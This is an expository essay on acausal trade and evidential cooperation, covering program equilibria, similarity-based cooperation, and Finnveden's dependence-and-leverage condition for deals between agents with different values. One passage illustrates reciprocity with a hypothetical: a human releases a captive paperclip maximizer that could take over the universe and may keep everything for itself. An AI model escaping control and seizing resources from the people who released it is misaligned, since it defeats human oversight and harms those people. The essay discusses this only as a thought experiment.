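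The theorem shows that cooperation is possible in a very wide range of games, but so are many other outcomes. In Finnveden's game, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and neither player can force the other below $0. If Bob pays Alice in whole cents, any payment from $1.00 (where Alice gains nothing) to $5.00 (where Bob gains nothing) is therefore part of some program equilibrium. That makes 401 possible deals, and making no deal is also an equilibrium.

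Suppose Alice submits a program that helps only if Bob's program will send at least $3, and Bob submits one that sends at most $2. Both programs work as intended, but no trade takes place. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that versions of FairBot for other games would turn those games into bargaining problems without solving them, so Alice and Bob would still have to settle how to divide the gains.

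Finnveden's procedure also left the exact payment undetermined, although within a narrower range. With a dependence c of 0.5, Bob's payment had to be between $2 and $2.50. If c were 1, the same calculation would allow any payment between $1 and $5, as the program game does. A stronger dependence between the players makes more deals worthwhile, but doesn't help them choose one.

### Programs that see only a similarity score

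*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a case between the symmetry argument and full access to the other's code. Each player submits a policy, and each policy receives a single, possibly noisy number measuring how different the two policies are.

In the paper's main example, cooperating gives the other player $3 and defecting earns the defector $1. Each player's policy is a threshold, and the player cooperates if the reported difference is no higher than that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both players choose a threshold of 1, the reported difference never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate.

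Neither player gains by lowering her threshold. If one player lowers hers by 0.1, the gap between the thresholds becomes 0.1, so her opponent cooperates only 90% of the time and she loses 0.1 × $3 = $0.30. She cooperates only 80% of the time, because her threshold is lower and the reported difference is higher. Defecting the other 20% of the time earns her an extra 0.2 × $1 = $0.20, so she loses $0.10 overall. If cooperating gave the other player less than $2, she would gain by lowering her threshold.

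The policies cooperate because they are similar, but the player choosing a policy doesn't need the symmetry argument. She can hold her opponent's policy fixed and see that choosing a less similar policy would cause her opponent's to defect more often. The paper considers the people who design the policies instead of the policies themselves, so it avoids the dispute over what an agent should do when it meets its copy.

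As in the folk theorem, any outcome that gives each player at least her minimax payoff is an equilibrium, here under some measure of difference. A measure with only two values, 0 and 1, is enough. But the measure may be contrived. Suppose cooperating gives the other player $2 instead of $3. One player could always cooperate while the other cooperates only two thirds of the time, so that they get about $1.33 and $2.33 respectively. A measure that supports this outcome can assign no difference to two quite different policies and a large difference to two copies of the same policy.

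The paper's other main theorem rules out such lopsided results under five conditions. Two concern the game and three concern the measure:

- The game is symmetric.
- Each player's payoff is the sum of one amount that depends on her own action and another that depends on the other player's.
- The measure treats the two players alike.
- No policy looks more similar to a given policy than a copy of it does.
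- A player can adopt a policy that looks as different as possible from her opponent's and still take nearly any action she likes, so a high score reveals nothing about what she will do.

Under these conditions, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for one player without harming the other. The proof relies on the fact that a player who was getting less could do better by submitting a copy of her opponent's policy. This result solves the problem of too many equilibria for the prisoner's dilemma, but not for Alice and Bob, whose game is asymmetric. Alice has different options from Bob, so she can't simply submit a copy of his policy, and the paper notes that there are many ways to define similarity in such games.

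The researchers also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They used a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating and defecting were complicated functions that the networks had to approximate. Each player would get −1 if both fully cooperated and −5 if both fully defected. The networks took turns adjusting to each other to raise their own payoffs. In 26 runs, they generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26.

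In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network separately to do well both against a copy of itself and against randomly generated policies. The networks cooperated almost fully after this training, but partly unlearned this behavior when they adjusted to each other, and 26 of the 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff was about −2.77, and the two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average. Simple methods can therefore find such equilibria, though only after training designed to produce roughly the right kind of policy.

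### Partial knowledge of the other program

Duclaux and colleagues examine how much the programs need to know. In their model, a program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. It cooperates if it assigns enough probability to programs it would cooperate with. The required probability is its level of caution.

In simulations with eight programs, including FairBot under another name, the programs could remove varying amounts of their uncertainty about the opponent's identity. For each level of caution in the main results, full cooperation became possible only above a certain amount of information. In one set of simulations, which measured programs by their behaviour, the threshold was 14% of the uncertainty removed for programs that required a probability of 50%, and 48% for programs that required 80%. Programs that required certainty needed to know exactly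 which program they faced.

In simulations where more successful programs became more common, every population fully cooperated above the threshold and none did below it. These results depend on the choice of eight programs and on an assumption about proofs whose length nobody has been able to determine. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appeared when the programs knew a lot about each other, but there was no single threshold.

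Their most general result assumes that Alice and Bob can each replace any program they submit with one that looks the same to the other's program but takes any action they like. Then, if the players don't randomize between programs, the only possible outcomes are Nash equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both defect. Bob could secretly switch to defection without changing what Alice's program does, so her program gives him no reason to cooperate.

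Testing a program has the same weakness. If Alice knows only how Bob's program behaves on certain test cases, he can submit one that passes the tests and defects in the real game. Tests can deter him only if his program can't distinguish them from the real game.

### Helping those who cannot help back

A conditional trader needs her partner's policy to respond to what she does. Oesterheld argues that superrational cooperation doesn't require this. An agent should help similar agents who can't help her, because her choice may be correlated with the choices of agents who can help her but whom she can't help.

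His donation circle illustrates this. Each player can help only the next player, so nobody can repay the one who helped her. In a circle of three, No. 1 can give to No. 2, No. 2 to No. 3, and No. 3 to No. 1. If the players reason alike, No. 1's gift to No. 2 is evidence that No. 3 will give to No. 1, even if No. 3 knows nothing about her in particular.

If the players don't reason alike, No. 1 has a reason to give only if No. 3's policy depends on hers. The players could arrange this by submitting programs that each give to the next player only if they can prove that the next player's program gives too. The argument for two FairBots then works for three, and all of them give. If No. 1 submitted a program that kept her money, No. 3's program would find no proof and would give her nothing. But if No. 3 could not read No. 1's program, or anything else that depended on it, No. 1 would have no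 reason to give, even if she and No. 2 could read each other's programs perfectly.

On a donation ladder where the players know their positions, a conditional policy doesn't help either. Nobody can give anything to No. 1, so no policy can reward her for giving.

Conditional cooperation therefore excludes anyone who has nothing to offer. *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (Soares, 2022) criticizes the assumption that agents who follow logical decision theories, a family that includes functional and updateless decision theory, will be friendly to each other. One person had suggested that a paperclip maximizer might leave humanity a few stars on game-theoretic grounds. Soares thinks this misunderstands the theories. An agent that cooperates to get more paperclips has no reason to give up stars unless doing so gets it more paperclips elsewhere. Similarly, PrudentBot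 benefits from CooperateBot's cooperation and gives nothing in return.

The weaker party needs both something to offer and a way to tell whether the stronger party would reciprocate. Suppose a woman has to decide whether to release a captive paperclip maximizer that could later take over the universe. She wants half the universe in return. She can't understand the maximizer's code well, but she thinks there is a 50% chance that it would give her half. She therefore expects a quarter of the universe on average and releases it. But she would also have released a maximizer that looked the same to her and intended to keep everything, so the one she released gains nothing by giving her half. It would have a reason to share only if she could tell the two apart and would release just the one that shares.

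### When there is no code to read

Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that their model is artificial, above all because the programs exchange source code with perfect reliability. They think people's ability to read each other only slightly resembles this. Governments and corporations may be closer, but Barasz and colleagues don't consider the application straightforward even there.

Alice, the paperclip maker, and Bob, the staple maker, have no code to exchange. Each can only reason about what kinds of agents might exist elsewhere and how they would decide. Alice could then act on her prediction, as Duclaux and colleagues' programs do, by making staples if she thinks it probable enough that Bob's policy is to make paperclips for agents who make staples.

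However, all of Alice's evidence comes from her own part of the universe. If Bob decided to keep making staples, nothing she has observed would change. If her prediction also stays the same whatever Bob decides, she cannot detect any change in his policy, and neither agent has a reason to help the other.

A defender of acausal trade has to deny that Bob should treat Alice's prediction as fixed when he decides. If Alice predicts Bob by accurately working through his reasoning, she will reach whatever conclusion he reaches, as the predictor does in Newcomb's problem. A functional decision theorist in Bob's position can't suppose that he defects while an accurate model of him cooperates, so he has a reason to help. An evidential decision theorist has a similar reason, because helping is evidence that Alice predicted he would help. A causal decision theorist would submit FairBot in a program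 game but still refuse to make paperclips for Alice, since nothing he does will affect her prediction.

In a comment under *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni says that an agent may have good reason to commit to a policy when the commitment causes others to predict it. He warns that it doesn't follow that she should act the same way when her policy has no causal influence on anyone's prediction. He thinks selection would work against agents who do so if it leaves them worse off, as paying in a single counterfactual mugging does.

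The program game avoids the dispute about twins only because the programs read each other. When Alice and Bob rely on inference, Bob's reason to help again depends on whether he should treat Alice's prediction as fixed when he decides. He also needs her prediction to be accurate enough that it would have been different if he were going to refuse.

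## How strongly choices must depend on each other for a deal to pay

Similar reasoning or accurate prediction can make one agent's help depend on the other's. Finnveden uses the strength of this dependence, c, to work out when agents with different options can both expect to gain from a deal.

He starts with a symmetric game in which Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to give the other $3. With c at 0.5, each expects to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by paying. In general, the expected gain is 3c − 1 dollars, which is positive if c exceeds one third.

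Buhler (2022), in the *Appendix* to a post on one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, analyses the same game with $1 added to every payoff. Alice thinks there is some probability that Bob is bound to choose as she does. If he isn't, he cooperates with a fixed probability, whatever she does. Alice should cooperate if the probability that Bob is bound exceeds one third, however likely he is to cooperate otherwise.

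The fixed probability does matter in Hofstadter's game, where cooperating costs a player $2 if the other cooperates but only $1 if the other defects. To weigh the cost, she has to know how likely the other is to cooperate. Buhler gives an informal proof, worked out with Johannes Treutlein's help, that the fixed probability drops out whenever each player's payoff is the sum of two amounts, one that depends only on her own action and one that depends only on the other player's. The games below all have this form.

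### When one player can choose how much to give

In Alice and Bob's transfer game, where her $1 gives him $5, a payment of t dollars from Bob leaves Alice with an expected gain of ct − 1 and Bob with 5c − t. Both gain only if t is between 1/c and 5c. Finnveden considers only c = 0.5, but simple arithmetic gives the range for other values:

| Dependence c | Alice needs more than | Bob will send less than | Can both gain? |
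|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $2.50 | $2.00 | No |
| 0.45 | $2.22 | $2.25 | Barely |
| 0.5 | $2.00 | $2.50 | Yes |
| 0.75 | $1.33 | $3.75 | Yes |
| 1 | $1.00 | $5.00 | Yes |

As c rises, Alice accepts a smaller payment because she is more confident of getting it, and Bob offers a larger one because he is more confident of getting her $5.

Finnveden generalizes the calculation to any two players. Suppose the deal costs Alice l_A and brings Bob g_B, while it costs Bob l_B and brings Alice g_A. Let c_AB be Alice's estimate of how much more probable Bob's cooperation is if she cooperates, and c_BA his corresponding estimate for her. The two may differ, since Alice and Bob may have different information. Alice and Bob both expect to gain if

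c_AB × g_A > l_A and c_BA × g_B > l_B.

Now suppose Bob can scale his contribution up or down by any factor k, which multiplies both his cost and Alice's benefit. The rule then takes three steps to derive:

1. Divide each inequality by its right-hand side. Alice gains if k × c_AB × g_A/l_A is greater than 1, and Bob gains if c_BA × g_B/(k × l_B) is greater than 1.
2. If both expressions are greater than 1, so is their product, from which k cancels.
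3. If the product is greater than 1, Bob can choose the k that makes the two expressions equal. Each is then the square root of the product and also greater than 1.

A deal that benefits both therefore exists exactly when

c_AB × c_BA × (g_B/l_A) × (g_A/l_B) > 1.

Alice's leverage is g_B/l_A, the amount Bob can gain for each unit she loses, and Bob's is g_A/l_B. In the transfer game, Alice's leverage is 5 and Bob's is 1, so if both dependences equal c, c² must exceed 1/5, which means c must exceed about 0.45.

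A strong dependence on one side can make up for a weak one on the other. If c_AB is 0.8 and c_BA is only 0.3, the product is 0.8 × 0.3 × 5 = 1.2, and any payment between $1.25 and $1.50 benefits both players. If either dependence is zero, no deal can benefit both players, however high the leverage.

The rule works only if at least one player can adjust how much they contribute. If Bob could send only $4 or nothing, then at c = 0.5 Alice would expect to gain $1 from the deal and Bob would expect to lose $1.50, so he would refuse even though the product is 1.25.

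Alice and Bob don't need a common measure of value to apply the rule. If Alice can make six staples for each paperclip she gives up, her leverage is 6 staples per paperclip. Counting staples in boxes of 100 would reduce her leverage to 0.06 boxes per paperclip, but Bob's leverage in paperclips per box would rise by a factor of 100, so the product of the two wouldn't change.

### The paperclip maker and the staple maker

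In her region, Alice can make six staples for each paperclip she gives up, and in his, Bob can make one paperclip for each staple he gives up. Finnveden supposes that each thinks their own cooperation makes the other only 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate. Multiplying these probabilities by the two exchange rates gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, which is far too low for a deal.

Alice needs far more paperclips than Bob would make. She gives up her paperclip for certain and has a 10% chance of influencing Bob, so she needs more than ten from him. Bob values a 10% chance of six staples at 0.6 staples, so he would make less than 0.6 of a paperclip.

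Finnveden then supposes that the universe contains a huge number of paperclip makers in Alice's situation and a huge number of staple makers in Bob's. Alice's dependence with each staple maker is still 0.1. Her dependence with each other paperclip maker is 0.2, and the staple makers have the same dependence among themselves.

With a million agents on each side, if Alice follows the deal, she expects 200,000 more paperclip makers and 100,000 more staple makers to follow it. Suppose each cooperating paperclip maker gives up one paperclip to make six staples, and each cooperating staple maker gives up k staples to make k paperclips. Alice expects to lose 200,000 paperclips and gain 100,000k, so she wants k to be more than 2. Bob expects to gain 600,000 staples from the paperclip makers and lose 200,000k through agents like himself, so he wants k to be less than 3. Any k between 2 and 3 benefits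 both sides.

Let n_A and n_B be the numbers of paperclip and staple makers, and let c_AA and c_BB be the dependences within each group. Alice and Bob now expect to gain if

c_AB × n_B × g_A > c_AA × n_A × l_A and c_BA × n_A × g_B > c_BB × n_B × l_B.

Multiplying these as before gives the condition for a deal in a large world:

(c_AB × c_BA)/(c_AA × c_BB) × (g_B/l_A) × (g_A/l_B) > 1.

With Finnveden's numbers the left side is (0.1 × 0.1)/(0.2 × 0.2) × 6 = 1.5, so a deal is possible.

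The two groups can trade even though Alice has no more influence on any single staple maker than she had on Bob, because the loss from cooperating has changed. When Alice is the only paperclip maker, she is certain to bear the whole loss. When there are a million, her own paperclip hardly matters, and nearly all the loss comes from other paperclip makers who might have kept making paperclips if she had.

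The formula also covers small groups if c_AA is an average that includes Alice herself, whose dependence on her own choice is 1. With n agents on each side, this average is 0.2 + 0.8/n. For n = 1, the average is 1 and the left side of the condition is again 0.06. The left side rises to 0.77 with ten agents on each side, passes 1 with eighteen and reaches 1.39 with a hundred. Adding more agents after that makes little difference.

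### Why the number of agents cancels

Neither n_A nor n_B appears in the final condition. Suppose there are ten times as many paperclip makers as staple makers. The paperclip makers then have ten times as much to lose for each staple maker who might help them, so they want each cooperating staple maker to make more than 20 paperclips for every one a paperclip maker gives up. Each staple maker can agree to make any number below 30, since ten times as many agents are making staples for each of them. A staple maker who can't make that many paperclips can still take part if each paperclip maker gives up less.

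In total, the staple makers still provide between two and three paperclips for each one the other group gives up. Group size changes how much each individual contributes, but not whether some deal would benefit both groups.

This holds only if the groups agree on their relative size. As Finnveden points out, agents may reasonably treat their own existence as evidence that agents like themselves are common. If each group believes it is twice as large as the other, the paperclip makers want k above 4 and the staple makers want it below 1.5. In this example, each group overestimating its relative size by about 23% is enough to prevent a deal.

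Finnveden also assumes that all the agents in a group are in the same situation with the same estimates, and that everyone knows this. He is optimistic that agents could still cooperate despite considerable variation, though a fair deal would be harder to find.

Oesterheld seems to give the number of agents a larger role. He concludes that cooperation can be worthwhile even when our correlation with any one agent is weak. He supposes that 99.99% of agents in the universe may have no correlation with us, perhaps because they have never heard of superrationality. If a billion agents remain, and our cooperation makes each 1% more likely to cooperate, we can expect ten million additional cooperators.

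Oesterheld distinguishes this from Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward outweighs everything else. Here, ten million cooperators is a likely outcome. Similarly, if each of a million balls in a box has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, the box very likely contains quite a few blue balls.

The two accounts are compatible. With enough agents, the agent's own sacrifice becomes negligible next to what the others do, and adding more agents after that doesn't help. Suppose only one agent in ten thousand on each side is correlated with Alice or Bob at all, so that all four dependences in Finnveden's example are ten thousand times smaller. The ratios between them stay the same, and the left side of the condition still approaches 1.5 as the numbers grow. But a deal would now require more than 220,000 agents on each side, instead of eighteen.

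### What the ratio measures

Oesterheld considers a case in which agents have different goals but always choose alike. Each of n agents can either produce b_u units of value by her own standards or produce b_other units for each of k other agents picked at random. If one agent chooses to help others, so does everyone else, and on average k of them help her. She should therefore help if k × b_other is greater than b_u. Oesterheld notes that the agent gives her own values no priority in this decision and does whatever produces the most value overall.

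All the dependences in this case equal 1, so the ratio (c_AB × c_BA)/(c_AA × c_BB) is also 1. Any pair of leverages whose product exceeds 1 would then be enough for a deal between two groups with different options. The ratio falls below 1 when agents' choices depend more on those who share their values than on those who don't. It therefore measures how far a case is from one where everyone reasons alike regardless of values.

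The product of the leverages has to make up the difference. The table assumes that both groups are equally affected.

| Dependence across values, as a share of dependence within a group | Ratio | The product of the leverages must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

An agent can have very high leverage when she has nearly run out of good ways to pursue her own aims. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little of it remains. She can reduce it slightly, for a gain of 1, or help to build a happy society full of art and science, which agents elsewhere would value at 100. One of those agents cares mostly about art and lives in a world with plenty of art and a great deal of suffering. If both have a leverage of 100, the product of their leverages is 10,000, and they can trade even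 if the dependence across values is little more than 1% of the dependence within each group.

The absolute level of dependence doesn't matter in a large world. If the paperclip makers doubled their estimates of their influence on everyone, c_AB and c_AA would both double and the ratio c_AB/c_AA would stay the same. Finnveden expects this ratio to be below 1 in practice, because agents can generally expect more influence on those who resemble them.

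Finnveden considers one apparent exception, an evidential decision theorist who thinks that hardly anyone alive before advanced AI shares her decision theory but that many AI systems will. She might have more influence on the average AI system than on the average person of her own time. But the AI systems would also doubt that they could influence people of her time, so the other half of the ratio would be correspondingly small. He is fairly convinced that the whole ratio stays below 1 in all reasonable cases, though he hasn't worked out which conditions on the agents' beliefs would guarantee this.

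### Whether dependence survives a difference in values

The figures of 0.1 and 0.2 are Finnveden's assumptions, and the true dependence between the choices of agents with different values may be much weaker than the dependence within a group.

Oesterheld doubts that an agent's choices are correlated only with those of close copies. Agents can use the same decision theory even if their minds are quite different, including in how they estimate probabilities. He admits that a definite conclusion is hard to reach without an agreed formal theory of decision-making.

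DiGiovanni, who expects much less correlation across values, applies his doubts at least to humans and early AI systems, and probably to advanced superintelligences as well. Buhler (2023), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, argues for a similar conclusion, though he considers DiGiovanni's version of the case better. (The title refers to an altruist's choice of which causes to prioritize.) Buhler's argument has four steps:

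1. Two agents need more than compatible decision theories for one's decision to be evidence of the other's. They must also process information in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence.
2. These conditions are so demanding that agents who meet them probably have a common origin, such as shared genes, experiences or mental architecture.
3. A common origin also shapes what agents value.
4. The agents whose decisions are linked to Alice's are therefore not a representative sample of superrational agents, and are especially likely to share her values.

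To support the second step, Buhler compares agents to animals. Two animals that look and behave exactly alike are usually related, although unrelated species sometimes evolve similar features. He also imagines Alice, after lunch, playing a prisoner's dilemma against either herself before lunch or a randomly chosen superrational agent from elsewhere in the universe. He expects readers to bet confidently that her earlier self is more likely to choose as she does.

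Most people probably would, but the comparison doesn't determine Finnveden's ratio. The dependence c_AA is an average over everyone who shares Alice's values, and few of them may be as close to her as she is to her earlier self. Suppose her dependence is 0.9 with her near-copies and 0.1 with everyone else, whatever their values, and the same is true of Bob. If near-copies make up a tenth of each group, the average within each group is 0.18, and the left side of Finnveden's condition is about 1.9. If they make up half, the average is 0.5 and the left side falls to 0.24. The deal stops being worthwhile when near-copies exceed about 18% of each group.

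Buhler's argument is therefore strongest for values that rarely arise outside one lineage. A wish to reduce suffering might arise independently in many places. If so, most agents with that wish would be no closer to Alice than the staple makers are.

Buhler also argues that the link between two agents' decisions is fragile. A person may respond differently to the same argument depending on her mood or on who presents it, so even two versions of Alice on different days may not be linked. If this weakened all the dependences equally, the ratio would not change. But Buhler's case would be stronger if this nearly eliminated the dependence between unrelated agents and left more of it between near-copies. For example, suppose the dependence is 0.001 between unrelated agents and 0.9 between near-copies. Then even if only 1% of each group are near-copies, the product of the leverages has to be about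 100.

A supporter of Oesterheld could reply that the link depends on why an agent cooperates. If Alice cooperates because Finnveden's general argument for his procedure convinces her, the argument should have a similar effect on staple makers who consider it. Buhler thinks the people he has met who disagree with him assumed that being superrational is more or less enough to link two agents' decisions. He thinks an agent's conclusion also depends on many small differences in how she weighs the argument. Neither side has measured how much these differences matter, and both rely largely on intuition about how agents reach decisions.

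### Negative dependence

Choices could also depend on each other negatively, so that Alice's cooperation made Bob's less likely. No amount of leverage would then make the deal worthwhile for her. Oesterheld considers negative dependence unlikely. Suppose someone believes that 0.1% of the agents who have thought about cooperating across the universe decide to do it, then learns that one randomly chosen agent did. They would naturally raise their estimate, but under negative dependence they would have to lower it. A few eccentric agents may do the opposite of what similar reasoning recommends, but Oesterheld doubts that evolution would produce many.

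An agent might try to create a negative correlation by changing herself so that she defects when others cooperate. Oesterheld thinks this would gain her nothing. If her choices are uncorrelated with anyone else's, she can simply defect. If they are positively correlated, others are likely to make the same change, and she should expect more defection.

He also shows that there is a limit to how negative the correlations in a group can be. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing. Covariance measures how far two agents' choices vary together. If cooperation is scored as 1 and defection as 0, the average covariance between pairs of n agents can't be lower than −1/(4(n − 1)), which is −1/76 for twenty agents. The highest possible average is 1/4, regardless of group size.

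This limit is less reassuring for trade between groups. Suppose half of a population wants paperclips and the other half wants staples. All the paperclip makers choose alike, and all the staple makers do the opposite. If each group is equally likely to be the one that cooperates, the average covariance is exactly at the lower limit, because the positive correlations within the groups almost cancel the negative ones between them. The limit therefore allows the pattern that would rule out trade. Oesterheld's better reason for dismissing this pattern is that nobody would expect agents with different values to respond to the same argument in opposite ways.

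### Practical importance

Buhler fully accepts that people should in theory cooperate in this way. He doubts that it should change what they do. An altruist would have a reason to change her priorities only if she met three conditions:

- Enough of the agents whose decisions are linked to hers have different values.
- She can find out what those values are and how common each one is.
- She knows which actions would serve the resulting compromise better than pursuing her own values would.

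Buhler focuses on the second condition because errors about others' values could make her help the wrong agents. He thinks she should assume by default that her best policy is the one she would have followed anyway, and that the burden of proof is on those who want her to change it.

He allows that the gains from trade might be large even if very few of the linked agents have different values, provided the total number of agents is enormous or infinite. Under Finnveden's condition, more agents can increase the gains, but if the ratio is very small, a deal is possible only with high leverage.

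Buhler published the piece some time after writing it, warning that he had stated his views more strongly than he held them and that he disagreed with parts of it. In a later comment, DiGiovanni wrote that his own argument "basically holds up," but that he didn't consider it very important compared with other topics. Some of the work on evidential cooperation was done at the Center on Long-Term Risk, but the center's *Overview* of that work states that the subject is not currently one of its research priorities. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) develops a fuller bargaining model in which agents are uncertain about one another's values and circumstances.

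With modest leverage, a small error in estimating the dependence can make a bad deal look good. In Finnveden's large-world example, the deal is worthwhile if the dependence across values is 0.1, but not if it is 0.08. With Oesterheld's suffering reducer and art lover, whose leverages multiply to 10,000, the deal would still be worthwhile if that dependence were as low as about 0.002. An agent who can't estimate the dependence precisely therefore has most reason to cooperate where she can help others a great deal while giving up very little of what she values.

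## Knowing what the other party values

Alice can't calculate her leverage until she knows what Bob wants. In the games so far, the rules supplied this information.

A player in the twin prisoner's dilemma could also work out what her twin values by asking what she would want in her twin's place. If she would like $1,000,000, so would her twin. She can work out what her twin is able to do in the same way. Her own existence also gives her some evidence that agents like her exist elsewhere.

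Alice, the paperclip maker, can't infer from her own values that Bob wants staples. She has to find out whether anyone like him exists, what he wants, whether he cares what happens in her part of the universe, and whether she can provide any of what he wants. If she is wrong about any of these, she may give up paperclips for nothing. Even if she and Bob reason similarly, the problem remains when their values differ, because she might know exactly how he pursues his goals without knowing what they are.

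### Five preconditions

Oesterheld lists five conditions that an agent must meet to gain from cooperating with others across the universe:

1. She cares about the state of the world, and not only about her own actions or state of mind.
2. She cares about what happens in places where other cooperators live.
3. Others can work out her values in enough detail.
4. Others have the power to promote those values.
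5. Everyone is better off if all cooperate than if nobody does.

The first condition excludes someone whose only moral aim is never to lie, because nobody far away can help her with that. Oesterheld cites a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers called themselves consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. He doubts that the condition excludes many of the others, since most people who refuse to kill also want fewer murders.

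The second condition may exclude more people. Most people in rich countries would save a child drowning in a nearby pond, but they give little to distant strangers. Someone who cares only about her own region can't benefit from anything done elsewhere. But a person who has never heard of other regions can still benefit, and a superrational agent may have reason to help her even though she can't help back, as in the donation circle.

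To illustrate the fourth condition, Oesterheld imagines the Namuhs, who think about acausal cooperation even more than humans do. They care only about their own species, which cannot exist under our laws of physics, and they don't count simulated Namuhs, so nobody in our part of the universe can do anything for them. He also imagines a civilization of brilliant mathematicians who want interesting new theorems but would probably discover for themselves any theorem that outsiders could offer.

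The fifth condition fails for a queen who wants paperclips and a king who wants staples, if each has a hundred tons of steel and can make either product equally well. Each gives up as much of their own product as they make for the other. The product of their leverages is 1, so they can't both gain even if their choices are perfectly correlated. Ignorance can create the same problem. Oesterheld points out that a queen who doesn't know exactly what the king cares about will be worse at producing it, which lowers her leverage.

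The more a small mistake matters, the more detail the third condition requires. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile. An agent that understood all of them except boredom might fill the future with repetitions of one excellent experience. If distant agents' values are also fragile, approximate help may be worth almost nothing to them.

Oesterheld thinks values are less fragile than that. He would much prefer a world of repetitive happiness to a world of suffering, though he admits that his own concern with suffering may influence this judgment. He adds that a helper doesn't have to benefit any particular species. An attempt to help that misses one group's values will still benefit groups with similar values, unless values form small clusters with nothing in between, in which case a near miss helps nobody. On Earth, for example, many people hold the moral views of the Bible or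 those of the Quran, but few hold a mixture. He considers this partly an accident of history, and expects that in a large enough universe other histories have produced agents with the values in between.

### Inferring distant values

Oesterheld proposes two sources of evidence, the values of humans, especially those who accept superrationality, and the processes that produce values, such as biological and cultural evolution. He suggests starting with values found on Earth and asking whether these processes would favour them elsewhere. Elsewhere, these processes would not favour attachment to the United States, but they might favour a wish to satisfy the preferences of others who can reciprocate.

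The relevant values are those that people apply to distant events. Someone who favours legalizing cannabis may still dislike her daughter smoking it, but only her view of other people's societies matters to agents far away. Oesterheld cites Paul Bain and colleagues, who asked people to imagine how a change such as legal cannabis would affect society in 2050. Participants supported a change mainly if they thought it would make people more caring and moral. Its expected effects on crime, poverty or economic development mattered less consistently. Oesterheld treats the finding as an illustration because participants may have taken kindness as a sign of general welfare, and the result may not hold for alien civilizations.

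Surveying people who already accept superrationality has a different weakness, because there are very few of them. On LessWrong, an online forum where these ideas are popular, about ten times as many members would take one box in Newcomb's problem as would take both. Members are also overwhelmingly liberal and unusually concerned about animals. Oesterheld compares them to computer users in 1970, who were a poor guide to today's users.

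A helper must also decide whether to go by what others want or by what they would want if they knew more. If a thirsty woman asks for a glass of water that she doesn't know is poisoned, most people would refuse to give it to her. But correcting other people's preferences is easy to abuse. Oesterheld, who worries about the suffering of wild animals, could tell himself that environmentalists would stop wanting to preserve nature if they understood it better. Environmentalists could tell themselves that he would want more nature if he had spent longer admiring it. He calls such self-serving arguments "superrationalizing."

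If Buhler is right that the agents linked to Alice are not a representative sample, even a perfect survey of superrational agents would cover the wrong population. He thinks Alice might need simulations to learn the linked agents' values, so detailed that running them would use more resources than she could gain from trade. He also notes that there are many more ways to promote something irrelevant than to promote the right thing.

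Oesterheld replies to a simpler version of the objection, that Alice should ignore other values because she can't be sure how common they are. She can't be sure how common her own are either. If she had grown up on a planet where everyone wanted paperclips, she might be justified in giving little weight to any other particular goal. People on Earth can see that values vary, so they have no reason to assume that their own are the most common. This reply doesn't answer Buhler, who could accept that Alice's values are rare in the universe and still expect them to be common among the agents linked to her.

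### The price of a wrong guess

In the transfer game with a dependence c of 0.5, the product of the dependences and leverages is 1.25, just above the 1 that a deal requires. Both players value money, so neither has to guess what the other likes. Suppose instead that Alice spends her $1 on something worth $5 to Bob if she judges his tastes correctly and nothing if she doesn't. Let q be the probability that she is right. The arithmetic below extends Finnveden's example and is not his.

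Bob now expects 0.5 × $5 × q, or 2.5q dollars, from Alice's cooperation, so he will pay less than that. Alice still needs more than $2 from him. They can agree only if 2.5q is greater than 2, so q must exceed 0.8.

If Bob also has to guess, a gift that costs him t dollars is worth t dollars to Alice with probability q and nothing otherwise. She needs 0.5qt to exceed 1, so t must be more than 2/q. Bob needs t to be less than 2.5q. Both conditions can hold only if q² exceeds 0.8, so q must be above about 0.89.

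In general, if P is the product when both gifts are certain to suit, q must exceed 1/P when one gift is uncertain and 1/√P when both are.

| Deal | P | Required q, one gift uncertain | Required q, both uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer game, c = 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Paperclip and staple makers in a large world | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Transfer game, c = 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Suffering reducer and art lover, with half as much dependence across values as within each group | 2,500 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |

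High leverage can therefore make up for poor knowledge, as long as a wrong guess merely wastes the gift. If a wrong gift would harm Bob as much as the right one would benefit him, he expects to lose from it whenever q is below 0.5, however high the leverage. In the transfer game with c at 0.5 and only Alice's gift uncertain, this possible harm raises the required q from 0.8 to 0.9.

Doubt about the partner's existence has the same effect, if c describes how the partner would behave if he exists. For a deal to be possible, Alice and Bob must each think it more than about 89% likely that the other exists. If they also doubt whether the other would value the gift, the two probabilities multiply. When both are 95%, the product is about 90% and a deal is barely possible, but when both are 94%, the product is about 88%, which is too low.

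### Treutlein's types

In a large enough universe, someone like Bob may well exist, so Alice needs to know how common such agents are. Treutlein models this as a game of incomplete information, in which players are unsure of one another's values and options. Each of the n players lives in a separate part of the universe and has a type that specifies her values and circumstances. The players share a prior probability distribution p over combinations of types. Once a player learns her own type, t, she assigns probability p(t′ | t) to any given other player having type t′.

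Treutlein assumes that each player's utility is a sum of separate contributions from all the players, and that beliefs, utilities and strategies depend only on type. If α assigns a strategy to every type, a player of type t expects

EU_t(α) = u_{t,t}(α_t) + (n − 1) Σ p(t′ | t) u_{t′,t}(α_{t′}),

where the sum runs over all types t′, including t, and u_{t′,t} is the utility that a player of type t′ provides to one of type t. The first term is what she does for herself, which hardly matters when n is large. Replacing α with a compromise β then benefits type t if

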